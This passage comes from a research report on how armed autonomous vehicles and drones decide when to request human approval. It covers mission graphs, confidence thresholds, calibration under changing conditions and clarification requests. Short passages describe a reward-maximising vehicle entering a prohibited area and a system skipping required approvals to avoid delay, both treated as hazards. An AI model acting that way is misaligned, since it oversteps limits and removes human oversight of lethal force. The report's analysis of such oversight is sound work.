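OWL also doesn't assume that different names refer to different things. If a rule allows only one next goal after success and a planner lists both "search" and "attack", the reasoner may infer that searching and attacking are the same goal. To prevent this, planners have to remember to declare that the goals are different. In 2022 Brutzman and colleagues were exploring SHACL, a related language for checking whether data has a required form, as a way to avoid both problems.

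### What has run at sea and in simulation

The Rational Behavior Model has worked at sea, but the part that handles ethical constraints doesn't seem to have been tested there. Brutzman and colleagues' first vehicle, Phoenix, was about six feet long and went to sea in the mid-1990s with its top level written in Prolog. They say the software worked well. The experience also convinced them that a mission can't, in general, be proved correct if its controller reasons in that way, and that simple graphs were enough for the missions they had in mind. In the early 2000s they used graphs for a larger vehicle, Aries, which, like Phoenix, carried no ethical constraints, and they showed that its missions were correctly programmed by going through every possible outcome.

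Most of the later evidence comes from simulation and from people typing answers. The search-and-sample mission ran in the group's simulator with the tactical and execution levels working. By 2020 the group had also demonstrated the eight-goal sailor mission, with a person supplying the outcomes. The other three missions had diagrams and layouts in the simulator, but *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2020) says all the missions still needed full demonstrations. It listed automatic testing of every route as future work, and the group has since written a program that does this and looks for infinite loops. According to a follow-on project sheet, Brutzman and Blais (2021), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, the group was still working towards field experiments.

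That is weak support for the 2020 conclusion that people can now keep control of armed vehicles over long distances and periods, even when an enemy disrupts communications. Raytheon, which makes missiles, paid for the study, and Wu worked for the company. As a next step, the study sensibly proposes making each vehicle qualify for its missions as sailors do, including through tests designed to provoke it into breaking its constraints.

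Outside NPS, Thierauf's *Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy* (2025) describes new mission software tested on Sentry, an underwater research vehicle at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. The software combines symbolic decisions, which people can understand and repeat, with machine learning and fast reactions. This work supports symbolic planning at sea, but Sentry is unarmed, so it has little bearing on approval for the use of force.

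### Fixed exits and numerical rewards

Many robots choose their actions by a different method, in which designers assign numerical rewards and penalties and the software looks for the highest expected total. The software may then break a rule when the expected reward outweighs the expected penalty. Suppose finishing a mission earns 100 points and entering a prohibited area loses 500. A short cut raises the chance of finishing from 30 to 90 percent but carries a 10 percent risk of entering the area. The expected gain is 60 points and the expected penalty is 50, so the vehicle takes the short cut. A penalty of 1,000 would stop it, but if someone then doubled the reward because the mission was important, the vehicle would take the short cut again.

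In a mission graph, the constraint exit doesn't depend on how valuable the mission is. Brutzman and colleagues consider this a main advantage of their method, and for a rule such as "never fire without approval" they are surely right. But designers can also put fixed limits on reward-based systems, which makes the difference between the two approaches smaller. Brutzman and colleagues credit Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein with showing that such systems can be made to obey precepts like the Golden Rule. Somebody also still has to judge risk when using a graph, for example by deciding whether a 10 percent chance of entering the prohibited area is enough to trigger the constraint exit.

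## Can the system recognise that a listed situation has arisen?

A planner's declaration that a vehicle "can identify" a stopped vessel or a group of civilians is only as reliable as the vehicle's sensors and recognition software. If these fail to recognise the situation, the vehicle doesn't request approval, and nobody ashore learns that it should have.

Suppose an armed drone must ask for approval before attacking a vehicle if civilians may be present, and it finds a truck with a family in the back. It could attack without asking because its sensors miss the family, or because they detect the family but the software doesn't classify them as civilians. In other cases, it could fail to ask because something has happened that nobody put on the list of situations that require approval. Better sensors would help only with the first of these problems.

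### Unseen, misread and unlisted facts

Darkness or a tarpaulin could hide the family from the drone's camera. Some weapons have no sensor that could detect such a situation. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz gives Schneider the example of a missile that homes in on radar. A pilot fires it at what he believes is an enemy radar, and partway through the flight the missile turns on its seeker and finds the signal. The radar may be on top of a school or a hospital, but its signal doesn't show that. If a force wants the system to request approval for strikes that could hit a hospital, the request has to come before launch, when somebody can look at a map.

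People can also see a fact and dismiss it. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes the transcript of an American airstrike in Afghanistan, in which analysts messaged a drone's crew about its video. The pilot immediately passed on their report of a possible rifle, but when they reported "at least one child" near a vehicle, the sensor operator swore, asked where, and said he didn't think they had children out at that hour. Software that averages its sources can do something similar, because one report of a child counts for little against four reports of adults. A trigger about civilians should therefore activate on any credible report, even if other sources disagree.

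The people in the truck might also be fighters who have tied a white shirt to the aerial. If the list mentions civilians but not surrender, it doesn't require the drone to ask for approval. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC, quoted in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, warns that fighters may surrender, civilians may enter the area, or a situation may arise that nobody anticipated. Engineers could program the drone to recognize a white flag, but Boulanin and colleagues point out that it would still lack the human ability to adapt a decision to the circumstances. The patrol boat's rule about asking before it does anything the card doesn't mention wouldn't help either, because the drone's card does mention attacking trucks and only the circumstances are new.

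### Schieman's three difficulties

Schieman (2022), of the U.S. Military Academy, thinks the problem is more fundamental than the limits of sensors. His paper, *LAWS and the Law*, responds to Arkin's argument that armies should adopt autonomous weapons if these follow the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do. Schieman agrees that soldiers often break those laws, but says they nearly always understand what the laws require. He gives three reasons why such understanding would be hard to achieve in a machine.

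Some rules are specific, such as "If the dishwasher is empty, rinse your dish and place it into the dishwasher", which gives an exact condition and action, much like a line of code. Others give permission, such as the chess rule that allows castling, and a good player knows when to use it. Others are abstract, such as "Treat people with respect", which covers countless cases without naming any. The laws of war range from very specific to very abstract, and a machine has to handle each kind of rule differently.

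The meaning of a word can also depend on the norms of the community using it. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. This rule can be very restrictive or restrict almost nothing, depending on how high a standard the community sets for what is reasonable.

Some judgments require reasoning about the whole situation and several rules at once. The Geneva Conventions protect vehicles marked with a red cross. In counterinsurgencies, Schieman says, rules of engagement (ROE) have often allowed soldiers to engage unmarked vehicles that appeared to be giving medical care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. An attack might comply with the ROE and still defeat the purpose of that protection, which is to help the wounded. To judge such an attack, a soldier has to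 consider both rules, the reasons for them and what the vehicle is doing.

One objection is that a weapon only has to behave lawfully, whether or not it understands the law. Schieman has some sympathy with this, but he answers that a machine trained on examples of lawful attacks would learn something close to "never target civilians", and nobody could be sure how close. It might then fail in a case unlike its examples. He accepts that larger models may overcome these difficulties sooner than people expect. Language models have become much better at interpreting legal texts since he wrote, but they still depend on sensors to detect, for example, what a truck is carrying.

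### Recognizing a hard case

Approval triggers allow a less demanding standard. If an unmarked vehicle may be carrying wounded people, the drone only has to recognize that the case is hard and ask a human whether to attack.

This handles many of the problems Schieman describes. Drafters can attach "ask" to any rule that contains "reasonable" or "proportionate", so the machine never has to interpret these words. A checker can detect when two coded rules conflict. The medical vehicle can have its own entry on the list, such as "ask if anyone is carrying or treating an injured person near the target".

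But the entry works only while the injured person is visible. Once he is inside, the drone sees an unmarked truck leaving the scene of a fight, which the ROE allow it to attack. Its software may correctly identify the object as a truck with 99 percent confidence. No rules clash and no vague word comes up, so the drone attacks without asking. The case is hard because the truck is carrying an injured person, whom the drone can't see. A machine that refers hard cases to people must still recognise them. That is easier than resolving them, because a crude detector that errs towards asking may be good enough.

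People can also fail to recognise that a listed situation has arisen. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally.

### A ridge in Khowst

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Ramos's platoon of U.S. Army Rangers had been fighting for twenty hours and had taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were hit, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

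A rule to ask when in doubt would have made no difference, since Ramos's inputs all agreed. The men did get approval, from a leader who was there and had the authority to give it. The agreement was probably also weaker evidence than it seemed. If three sources are each wrong one time in ten (an invented figure) and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand. But if two teams look at the same distant figures after hearing the same warning, the chance of a shared error could be close to one in ten.

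Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. To flag a contradiction, the AI would have needed data that contradicted the other feeds. The obvious choice is the position of every Ranger on the ridge, where three platoons had landed.

A friendly-fire case from 2011 shows what such a check involves. According to a press account reproduced in *Modern Military Operations*, the crew of a Predator drone saw the heat of three people at 8:40 one morning, and muzzle flashes a minute later. The three might be insurgents if they were firing east, towards American lines, or Americans if they were firing west. Ground forces had just reported contact with the enemy, and everyone proceeded as if the fire was going east. The strike hit American troops. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*,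 the troops had been told to take positions about 50 yards west of a road, but walls blocked their way and they went farther west. They came under fire, seemingly from buildings still farther west, and shot back.

The crew had the decisive cue on the screen and misread it. Software could compare the direction of fire with the positions of friendly troops and ask for human approval when the two don't fit an enemy attack. But somebody would have to list that comparison in advance, and the software would need the troops' live positions, because the plan gave the wrong location for these men.

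Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. His case supports helping the person who decides more than it shows that the person's judgment is reliable.

### Scores and thresholds

A confidence trigger, like the ethical governor, compares the recognition software's score, usually between 0 and 1, with a threshold. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the mathematics to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a system should decline to answer if errors and refusals are both penalised.

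The method works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the software is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that of all the predictions a calibrated detector scores at 0.8, about 80 percent should be correct. For a score *p* that a vehicle is civilian, this means

Pr(civilian | score = *p*) = *p*

With calibrated scores, a commander can derive the threshold from what he is willing to tolerate. Let λ be the number of needless requests he would accept to avoid one missed request. Not asking about a vehicle then has an expected cost of λ*p*, and asking has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. He should want the drone to ask when λ*p* is at least 1 − *p*, which gives

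*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) proposes the same rule for car cameras, where λ is the number of false alarms accepted to avoid one missed object. Under this rule, a commander who would accept 99 needless requests for approval to avoid one missed request should set the threshold at 1 percent.

Suppose a drone examines 10,000 vehicles behind enemy lines, of which 1 in 100 is civilian. Its software is perfectly calibrated and gives only four scores. It puts the chance of a civilian vehicle at 50 percent for 80 vehicles, 5 percent for 820, 1 percent for 1,100 and 0.1 percent for the remaining 8,000. These groups contain 40, 41, 11 and 8 civilian vehicles. The threshold then has these effects:

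| Ask if the chance of a civilian vehicle is at least | Requests | Needless requests | Missed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 percent | 900 | 819 | 19 |
| 1 percent | 2,000 | 1,908 | 8 |
| 0 (always ask) | 10,000 | 9,900 | 0 |

With the 5 percent threshold, the drone attacks without asking only when it estimates a probability above 95 percent that the target is military. It makes 9,100 such attacks, and 99.8 percent of them are on military targets. The other 19 are on civilian vehicles, out of the 100 it meets. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when civilians are rare, because a drone that attacked every vehicle without asking would be right 99 percent of the time.

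Each further reduction in missed requests requires more needless requests per civilian vehicle caught. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 1 percent catches 11 more vehicles, with 99 needless requests for each. Catching the last 8 requires 999 needless requests for each.

The scores also depend on how common civilians are. Suppose refugees start using the road and 1 vehicle in 10 is now civilian, but the software still assumes 1 in 100. A vehicle that it scores at 0.1 percent now actually has about a 1.1 percent chance of being civilian, so the drone should ask about it but doesn't. If the software recognizes each kind of vehicle as well as before, the 1 percent threshold now misses 80 civilian vehicles out of every 10,000 vehicles on the road, instead of 8.

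### When the light or weather changes

Detectors are unlikely to be perfectly calibrated in practice. Taylor and colleagues tested a widely used object detector, YOLOv8x, on photographs taken from cars. Using a method related to conformal prediction, a statistical technique for limiting errors, they set the detector's threshold so that it would miss at most 20 percent of objects in photographs from clear days. At night, the same threshold missed 28 to 36 percent. Setting new thresholds for night brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. If each false alarm became an approval request, there would be too many for anyone to answer.

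In a separate set of photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, thresholds set for each kind of weather needed only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. But the system has to identify the weather to choose the right threshold, and Taylor and colleagues couldn't reliably detect fog from the camera alone.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) seems more encouraging. It found that YOLO detectors stayed well calibrated in bad weather, with an average gap between confidence and correctness of no more than 0.03 in any condition. Two other detector families did worse. This is compatible with the previous finding because the measure covers only the objects that a detector reports. A pedestrian whom the detector misses in the dark has no score and doesn't affect the calibration, although such misses matter most for a trigger about civilians.

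The evidence is worse for overhead images, the kind drones usually take. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image-recognition models on satellite and aerial pictures, some with simulated cloud and other disturbances. On two sets of clean colour pictures, the average calibration error was about 0.02. Under heavy cloud it rose to 0.25 for models trained on everyday photographs and 0.44 for those trained on overhead images. At the highest cloud level, average accuracy fell to 15 percent, but models that could decline to answer when their confidence was low still answered nearly everything. Two standard remedies, rescaling the scores and combining several models, couldn't counteract this. A third roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. The models classified scenes and land types, not vehicles, so the figures don't transfer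 directly to targeting, but a drone that behaved like this would rarely ask for human approval in heavy cloud, when it was most likely to be wrong.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found the same pattern in other data, including cancer images from a hospital whose data the model hadn't trained on. Models became worse at declining the cases they would get wrong as the data differed more from their training data.

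Software may also fail to detect that evidence is missing. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Google's Gemini model answered questions about videos, and its confidence changed only modestly when it received a third of the frames. The paper recommends limits based on both the available evidence and confidence. For example, a drone could be required to ask for human approval whenever its camera has had a clear view of the vehicle for less than ten seconds. A timer and a check for dropped frames can enforce part of this rule without any judgment about the vehicle.

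*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a detector's confidence according to how unusual the detector's internal description of an object is. In tests on a camera-based detector and a laser-scanning detector for automated vehicles, this method outperformed standard recalibration in both familiar and changed conditions.

### Objects the software has never met

An ordinary classifier has to put everything into one of the classes it has learned. If it was trained only on tanks, trucks and missile launchers, it will label a combine harvester as one of them. Open-set recognition is meant to add an "unknown" option, which could trigger a request for human approval. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that the range of possible unknowns is so large that it is hard to prepare for.

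Engineers can flag an object as unfamiliar when the classifier's confidence score is low, or when the object lies far from the training examples in the classifier's internal representation. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports that large comparisons have repeatedly found simple confidence scores hard to beat once a classifier is well trained.

The most dangerous unknown objects closely resemble something on the target list. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, show that classifiers often accept such objects with high confidence, and that more powerful image models can make this worse. Their method accepts an object only when there is enough evidence for the class the software has chosen, instead of applying one threshold to every class. In tests that included aircraft types, it substantially reduced confident mistakes without rejecting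 more known objects.

A good overall score may come mostly from easy cases like tanks and hide poor performance on other classes of object. *GHOST* (2025) criticises evaluations of open-set recognition for overlooking differences between classes. A commander should therefore ask how often the software mistakes buses and ambulances for targets.

A separate monitor can watch for signs that conditions have changed. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), researchers left birds and planes out of a classifier's training. Its scores lost their calibration when these appeared, and a running statistical chart detected the loss, but only when the researchers had set it to look for the right kind of change. The chart compares the scores with what the objects really were, information a drone may never receive, so it is probably more useful between missions than during one. *Distribution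 Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), which takes search-and-rescue drones as an example, also measures how long detection takes. For a weapon, detection time is as important as accuracy, because an alarm raised after the attack is useless.

### Asking unless the action is clearly permitted

A cautious designer can apply the patrol boat's treatment of fog to every fact that makes an attack permissible. The drone then attacks without asking for approval only when it has confirmed all of those facts. A blocked camera or an object labelled "unknown" would make it ask, even if nobody had listed that situation.

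This design still can't catch errors that the system makes with high confidence. In the worked example, if "positively established" means that the chance of a civilian vehicle is below 1 percent, the drone attacks 8 civilian vehicles without asking. If haze hid the signs of civilian use on half of the other 92, so that they too were given a 0.1 percent chance of being civilian, it would attack 54 civilian vehicles without asking. The number of requests would fall only from 2,000 to 1,954, so the officer answering them would be unlikely to notice.

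The main burden is the time people spend answering requests. At 30 seconds each, 2,000 requests take nearly 17 hours, compared with 40 minutes for the 80 requests at the 50 percent threshold. An enemy can cause more requests by making his vehicles hard to classify. The design takes up the least time in places with little clutter, such as the open ocean, where Ramos too thinks autonomous weapons may work. It takes up the most in a city street, where the drone would have to request approval for nearly everything and a force might do better to keep a person in control throughout.

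Triggers based on place and time depend less on recognition. Even if its confidence scores are misleading, a drone that can't tell whether there are civilians in a truck can still ask for approval whenever a village is within 500 metres or a minute has passed since its last clear view.

Some drone makers in Ukraine have taken the opposite course. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that in 2024 a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. AI identified the targets, but the drones' maker said of the chosen area, "we know everything will be dead". A soldier who tries to surrender there must rely on whoever chose the area to have considered that possibility before the launch.

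## How can a system tell that its instructions are ambiguous or incomplete?

A system can recognise every vessel in a harbour and still do the wrong thing because its orders were unclear. To avoid this, it needs to send a clarification request to find out what an instruction means or leaves out. Software can find gaps in an order fairly reliably if somebody has defined what a complete order contains. It has more trouble noticing that a phrase could have another meaning, and in recent tests AI agents seldom asked about missing rules.

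An order can be defective in four ways. Suppose the port commander sends these orders to the uncrewed patrol boat:

| Defect | Order | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing element | "Follow the trawler." | The order gives no time or place to stop. |
| Several readings | "Stay close to the ferry." | Two ferries are in port, and "close" could be 20 metres or 200. |
| Conflict | "Escort the tanker to the outer buoy." | The buoy is outside the port boundary, which the boat may not leave without approval. |
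| Overtaken by events | "Guard the ferry at berth 2 until six." | The ferry moved to berth 5 at half past four. |

The third order may mean that the port commander approves of crossing the boundary, or that he has forgotten where it runs. The boat can't tell which from the order alone.

### Order formats and briefing back

Armed forces deal with ambiguous or incomplete orders partly by writing every order in the same format. A U.S. Army military police manual (copy hosted by The Black Vault) prescribes five paragraphs for the body of an order: situation, mission, execution, supplies and support, and command and communications. A lieutenant who knows the format can see at once when the last paragraph is missing, and ask which radio frequency to use. The format doesn't help when a paragraph is present but vague.

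Officers check whether an order is clear and complete by briefing it back to its author. Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* describes a confirmation brief, in which subordinate commanders explain how they understand the intent, and the senior commander and his staff look for gaps in the plan and discrepancies between his plan and theirs. In Chief Executive's *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said*, a former battalion commander explains that the military links this brief with commander's intent and with the backbrief, in which subordinates typically explain how they will carry out the mission.

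Briefing back works only if the subordinate restates the order in different words. Repeating "stay close to the ferry" shows the commander only that the subordinate heard the order. If the subordinate instead says "I'll keep 200 metres behind the car ferry", the commander can tell him if he has the wrong ferry.

### Checking the fields of a command

Software can copy the order format by requiring certain fields. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, designed such a check for an operator who directs up to five drones by voice. Speech-recognition software transcribes the command. A small language model then turns it into four fields: the action, the drone or team that must carry it out, any details such as a place, and a score for the model's confidence in its interpretation. The action must be one of 13, such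 as inspect, land or abort. The program then makes these checks in order:

1. If it finds no command in the transcript, it notifies the operator.
2. If the drone can't perform the action in its present state, it rejects the command. For example, a drone on the ground can't land.
3. If the confidence is below a lower threshold, it asks the operator to repeat the command.
4. If the command needs an addressee and has none, it notifies the operator. If several drones fit, it starts a procedure to settle which one the operator meant.
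5. If the action is critical, it asks for confirmation however high the confidence is.
6. It carries out the command if the confidence reaches an upper threshold, and otherwise asks for confirmation.

The fourth check catches "return to base" when the operator forgets to name a drone. The second catches some commands that no longer fit the situation. None of the checks compares the command with other orders.

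Ameri and colleagues tested the language processing on synthetic speech in 11 accents. The system identified both the action and the addressee correctly in 70 percent of commands with clean audio and 63 percent with background noise. Without rules for correcting misheard words, such as "drone tree" for "drone three", the figures were 51 and 42 percent. Some of the remaining errors would lead to a request for confirmation, since the model lowers its confidence whenever it corrects a word. But if the software transcribes "drone three" as "drone two", every field contains a permitted value and the command looks complete.

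Their policy also requires confirmation before an abort, because the system could otherwise mishear "report" as "abort" and end a mission. On an armed drone, waiting for confirmation could delay an urgent stop. It would be safer for the drone to hold fire immediately and then ask whether the operator meant it, much as Arkin's design lets one person stop a shot without first explaining why.

Extra fields can help with the other two defects. If the order to guard the ferry records that it depends on the ferry being at berth 2, the boat can keep checking this and ask for new instructions when the ferry moves. To find conflicts, the boat can plan its whole route when it receives an order and run the plan through its rule checker. This would reveal the problem with the outer buoy before the boat sets off, instead of at the port boundary with a tanker behind it. Officers have to write down facts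 they normally take for granted, which takes some discipline.

### Sending back a restated plan

A restated plan works like a confirmation brief. Before it starts, the boat turns the order into positions, times and first actions, and sends these to the officer. For "stay close to the ferry", it might send "I will keep 50 metres behind the car ferry until it docks". A mission graph can serve the same purpose. The restatement has to replace vague words with specific ones, just as a lieutenant's does, because a language model can easily write a fluent paragraph about staying close to the ferry without giving a distance.

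When the boat changes its plan, it should report the reason along with the change. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) considers a command system that reorders priorities by itself as the situation develops. A change based on new intelligence looks the same from outside as one based on a misreading of the commander's intent, and either can give new tasks to the units below. If the patrol boat reports only that it is now guarding berth 5, the commander can't tell whether it has adapted sensibly or misread his intent, but if it also reports that the ferry moved there at half past four, he can check whether the change makes sense.

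Recognizing ambiguous or incomplete instructions matters most for orders that rely on commander's intent, because they leave the most for the subordinate to work out. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that the growing use of AI in military command raises doubts about whether all the principles of this style of command can apply to machines.

### Asking only when the readings lead to different actions

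If officers had to check a restatement of every order, they would have little time for anything else. A system can instead compare the possible readings of an order and ask for clarification only when they lead to different actions. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) likewise defines a request to an AI agent as underspecified when its words and the available context don't determine which sequence of actions the user wants. Whether an order is clear therefore depends on the situation as well as the wording.

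The method has three steps:

1. A language model writes several readings of the order, using what it has about the situation.
2. A planner works out what the system would do under each reading.
3. A program compares the plans. If they match in every way that matters, the system goes ahead. If they don't, it asks about the difference.

Suppose the port commander tells the autonomous boat to film the white boat at the fuel dock, but there are two. If they are moored side by side, one pass covers both, so the autonomous boat has no reason to ask. If they are leaving in opposite directions, it has to know which one he meant. Engineers must decide in advance which differences between plans matter, because two plans will seldom match to the metre.

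The method fails if the model doesn't produce the reading the commander intended. If the model produces it one time in five, and each attempt is independent, five attempts will miss it 33 percent of the time and ten attempts 11 percent. If local sailors call the old coal wharf "the fuel dock" and the model hasn't been given that name, it may never produce the right reading. All its plans then agree, and the boat films the wrong place without asking for clarification.

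Asking also helps only if the person has the answer. In its review of recent work, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) mentions a distinction between uncertainty about what the user wants and uncertainty in the model's own predictions. The port commander knows which ferry he meant, but he may not know whether a shape in the fog is a ferry.

According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), asking a question has no positive information value if the answer would not change the system's beliefs, its authorization, or the value of its possible actions. Approval requests can be worth sending even when clarification requests aren't, because approval changes the system's authorization. For example, the port commander may permit the boat to fire without telling it anything new about the target.

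### Weighing the answer against the interruption

Even if two readings of an instruction lead to different actions, the difference may be too small to justify interrupting an officer. Under the value-of-information rule, the system asks when the expected gain from the answer outweighs the burden of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

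Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents. Let *b*(θ) be the probability that the user meant θ, and *U*(θ, *a*) the value of action *a* if he did. The value of acting now is the expected value of the best available action:

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*)

For a question *q*, the agent considers each possible answer *y*, its probability *p*(*y*), and the revised probabilities *b*ᵧ it would have after hearing that answer. The value of the question is the expected improvement:

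VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*)

For each question *q*, the agent computes VoI(*q*) − *c*, the value of the information minus a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero. Otherwise it acts without asking.

Suppose the port commander orders the patrol boat to follow the white boat, and two white boats are leaving in opposite directions. Following the right one is worth 10 points, and asking costs 1 point for the officer's time and the delay. The officer always answers correctly. With these invented values, the rule gives:

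| Chance of the likelier reading | Value of following the wrong boat | Value of acting now | Value after an answer | Gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 0 | 7 | 10 | 3 | Ask |
| 95 percent | 0 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | Act |
| 95 percent | −100 | 4.5 | 10 | 5.5 | Ask |

The patrol boat's confidence in its reading of the order is the same in the last two rows, but in the third row the other white boat may be carrying explosives. A system with a fixed confidence threshold would treat the two cases alike. When the order has two possible readings and the officer is reliable, the rule reduces to the earlier test for a trigger, *r* × *H* > *c*, where *r* is the chance that the answer changes the action and *H* is the value of that change.

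The gain shrinks if the officer makes mistakes. If he names the wrong boat 10 percent of the time, the gain in the first row falls from 3 to 2. If he is wrong 30 percent of the time, it falls to zero, because his answer is then no more reliable than the boat's own guess.

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities and simulate the possible answers, using only questions with a fixed set of replies. They tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without a threshold tuned for each task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses much the same rule and compares it with a version that looks for the most informative question. An informative question can still be a waste of time, because the patrol boat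 could learn a lot about the white boats' engines without finding out which boat to follow.

A serious weakness of the rule for military use is that the system supplies its own probabilities. If the true chance in the first row is 70 percent but the model estimates 99 percent, the calculated gain is 0.1 and the boat doesn't ask a human. Someone also has to assign numerical values to a fisherman's death and to ten seconds of an officer's attention.

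For these reasons, a force shouldn't apply the rule to approvals that the ROE require. A boat that weighed the drawbacks of asking before every shot could skip a required approval to avoid the delay, just as a vehicle with numerical rewards may take a prohibited shortcut. The rule suits questions about what an order means, because no one requires the boat to ask them.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

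Conformal prediction can work with unreliable probabilities because it first measures how unreliable they are. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind used it to build KnowNo, a program that decides when a robot following spoken or written instructions should ask a person for help. Later researchers have built on their method.

One of their examples is a robot that someone tells to put the bowl in the microwave, when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo works in four steps:

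1. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability of being the right one.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from a calibration set, which in the experiments contained 400 scenarios with the right option marked. For each scenario, the program computes a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With *N* scenarios and a permitted failure rate ε, it takes the score *q̂* at position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is 1 − *q̂*.

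With 400 scenarios and a permitted failure rate of 15 percent, the program takes the 341st score. Suppose that score is 0.88, which makes the threshold 0.12. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.60, the metal bowl 0.25 and everything else less than 0.12, two options remain and the robot asks. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.92, only that option remains, and the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave.

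The method guarantees that the set of remaining options *C* will contain the right one often enough:

Pr(right option ∈ *C*) ≥ 1 − ε

As long as the person answers correctly, the robot chooses wrongly only when the right option is not in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a bad model produces a low threshold, which leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks more questions. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last options on the list, the robot still met its target but asked more often. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the worst step of each task so that the guarantee covers the whole task. They also make the threshold slightly stricter in case the calibration scenarios are unrepresentative by chance.

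In simulation, with a target success rate of 85 percent, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than the methods it was compared with. A real robot arm then used KnowNo to sort toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. With a target of 75 percent, the arm completed the task in 74 percent of trials, compared with 38 percent for a version that never asked for help. But it asked at 58 percent of steps and in 92 percent of trials, so the person still had to stay nearby. A simpler method that planned equally well asked at 72 percent of steps and in every trial.

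### What the guarantee leaves out

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee applies only while new cases come from the same mix of situations as the calibration cases. A navy that calibrates its boats on peacetime orders has no guarantee for the first night of a war, when officers may write shorter orders and refer to things that never came up in exercises. Ren and colleagues needed only about four hours to label 400 multi-step examples, so a staff could recalibrate often, but only after the new kind of case had happened.

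The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose a system with a target of 95 percent receives 1,000 orders, 20 of which concern crews that may be surrendering. It could misread all 20, plus up to 30 of the others, and still meet the target. A commander who cares especially about surrender would need a separate calibration set for it, or a rule that the system always asks in such cases. Ren and colleagues add that the guarantee assumes the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action. If a camera error leads to the metal bowl being described as plastic, the robot may microwave it without asking.

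A stricter target costs more questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small language model to leave fewer options open, and tested it on simulated errands such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. With a target of 95 percent, the untrained model was so confidently wrong that the method kept all six possible actions at every step, and so asked every time. Ordinary training reduced the questions to 12.7 percent of steps, and their own method reduced them to 9.7 percent. With their method, the target had these effects:

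| Target | Steps with a question | Missions completed correctly, with help | Missions planned without any question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 percent | 1.0% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| 90 percent | 4.4% | 97.6% | 70.3% |
| 95 percent | 9.7% | 98.7% | 49.8% |
| 96 percent | 13.3% | 99.0% | 38.3% |

Raising the target from 85 to 96 percent made questions about thirteen times as frequent, but the share of correct missions rose by only two percentage points. The stricter targets helped little because the model already did better than the lower ones required.

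Wang and colleagues also tried the model in a smaller grid with traffic cones, hydrants and cars, without recalibrating it. It was correct in 98.1 percent of 80 missions, still above the 95 percent target. That is encouraging, but only the objects and layout had changed, while the types of task stayed the same, and an enemy trying to confuse the system would change much more.

### Do AI agents notice what is missing?

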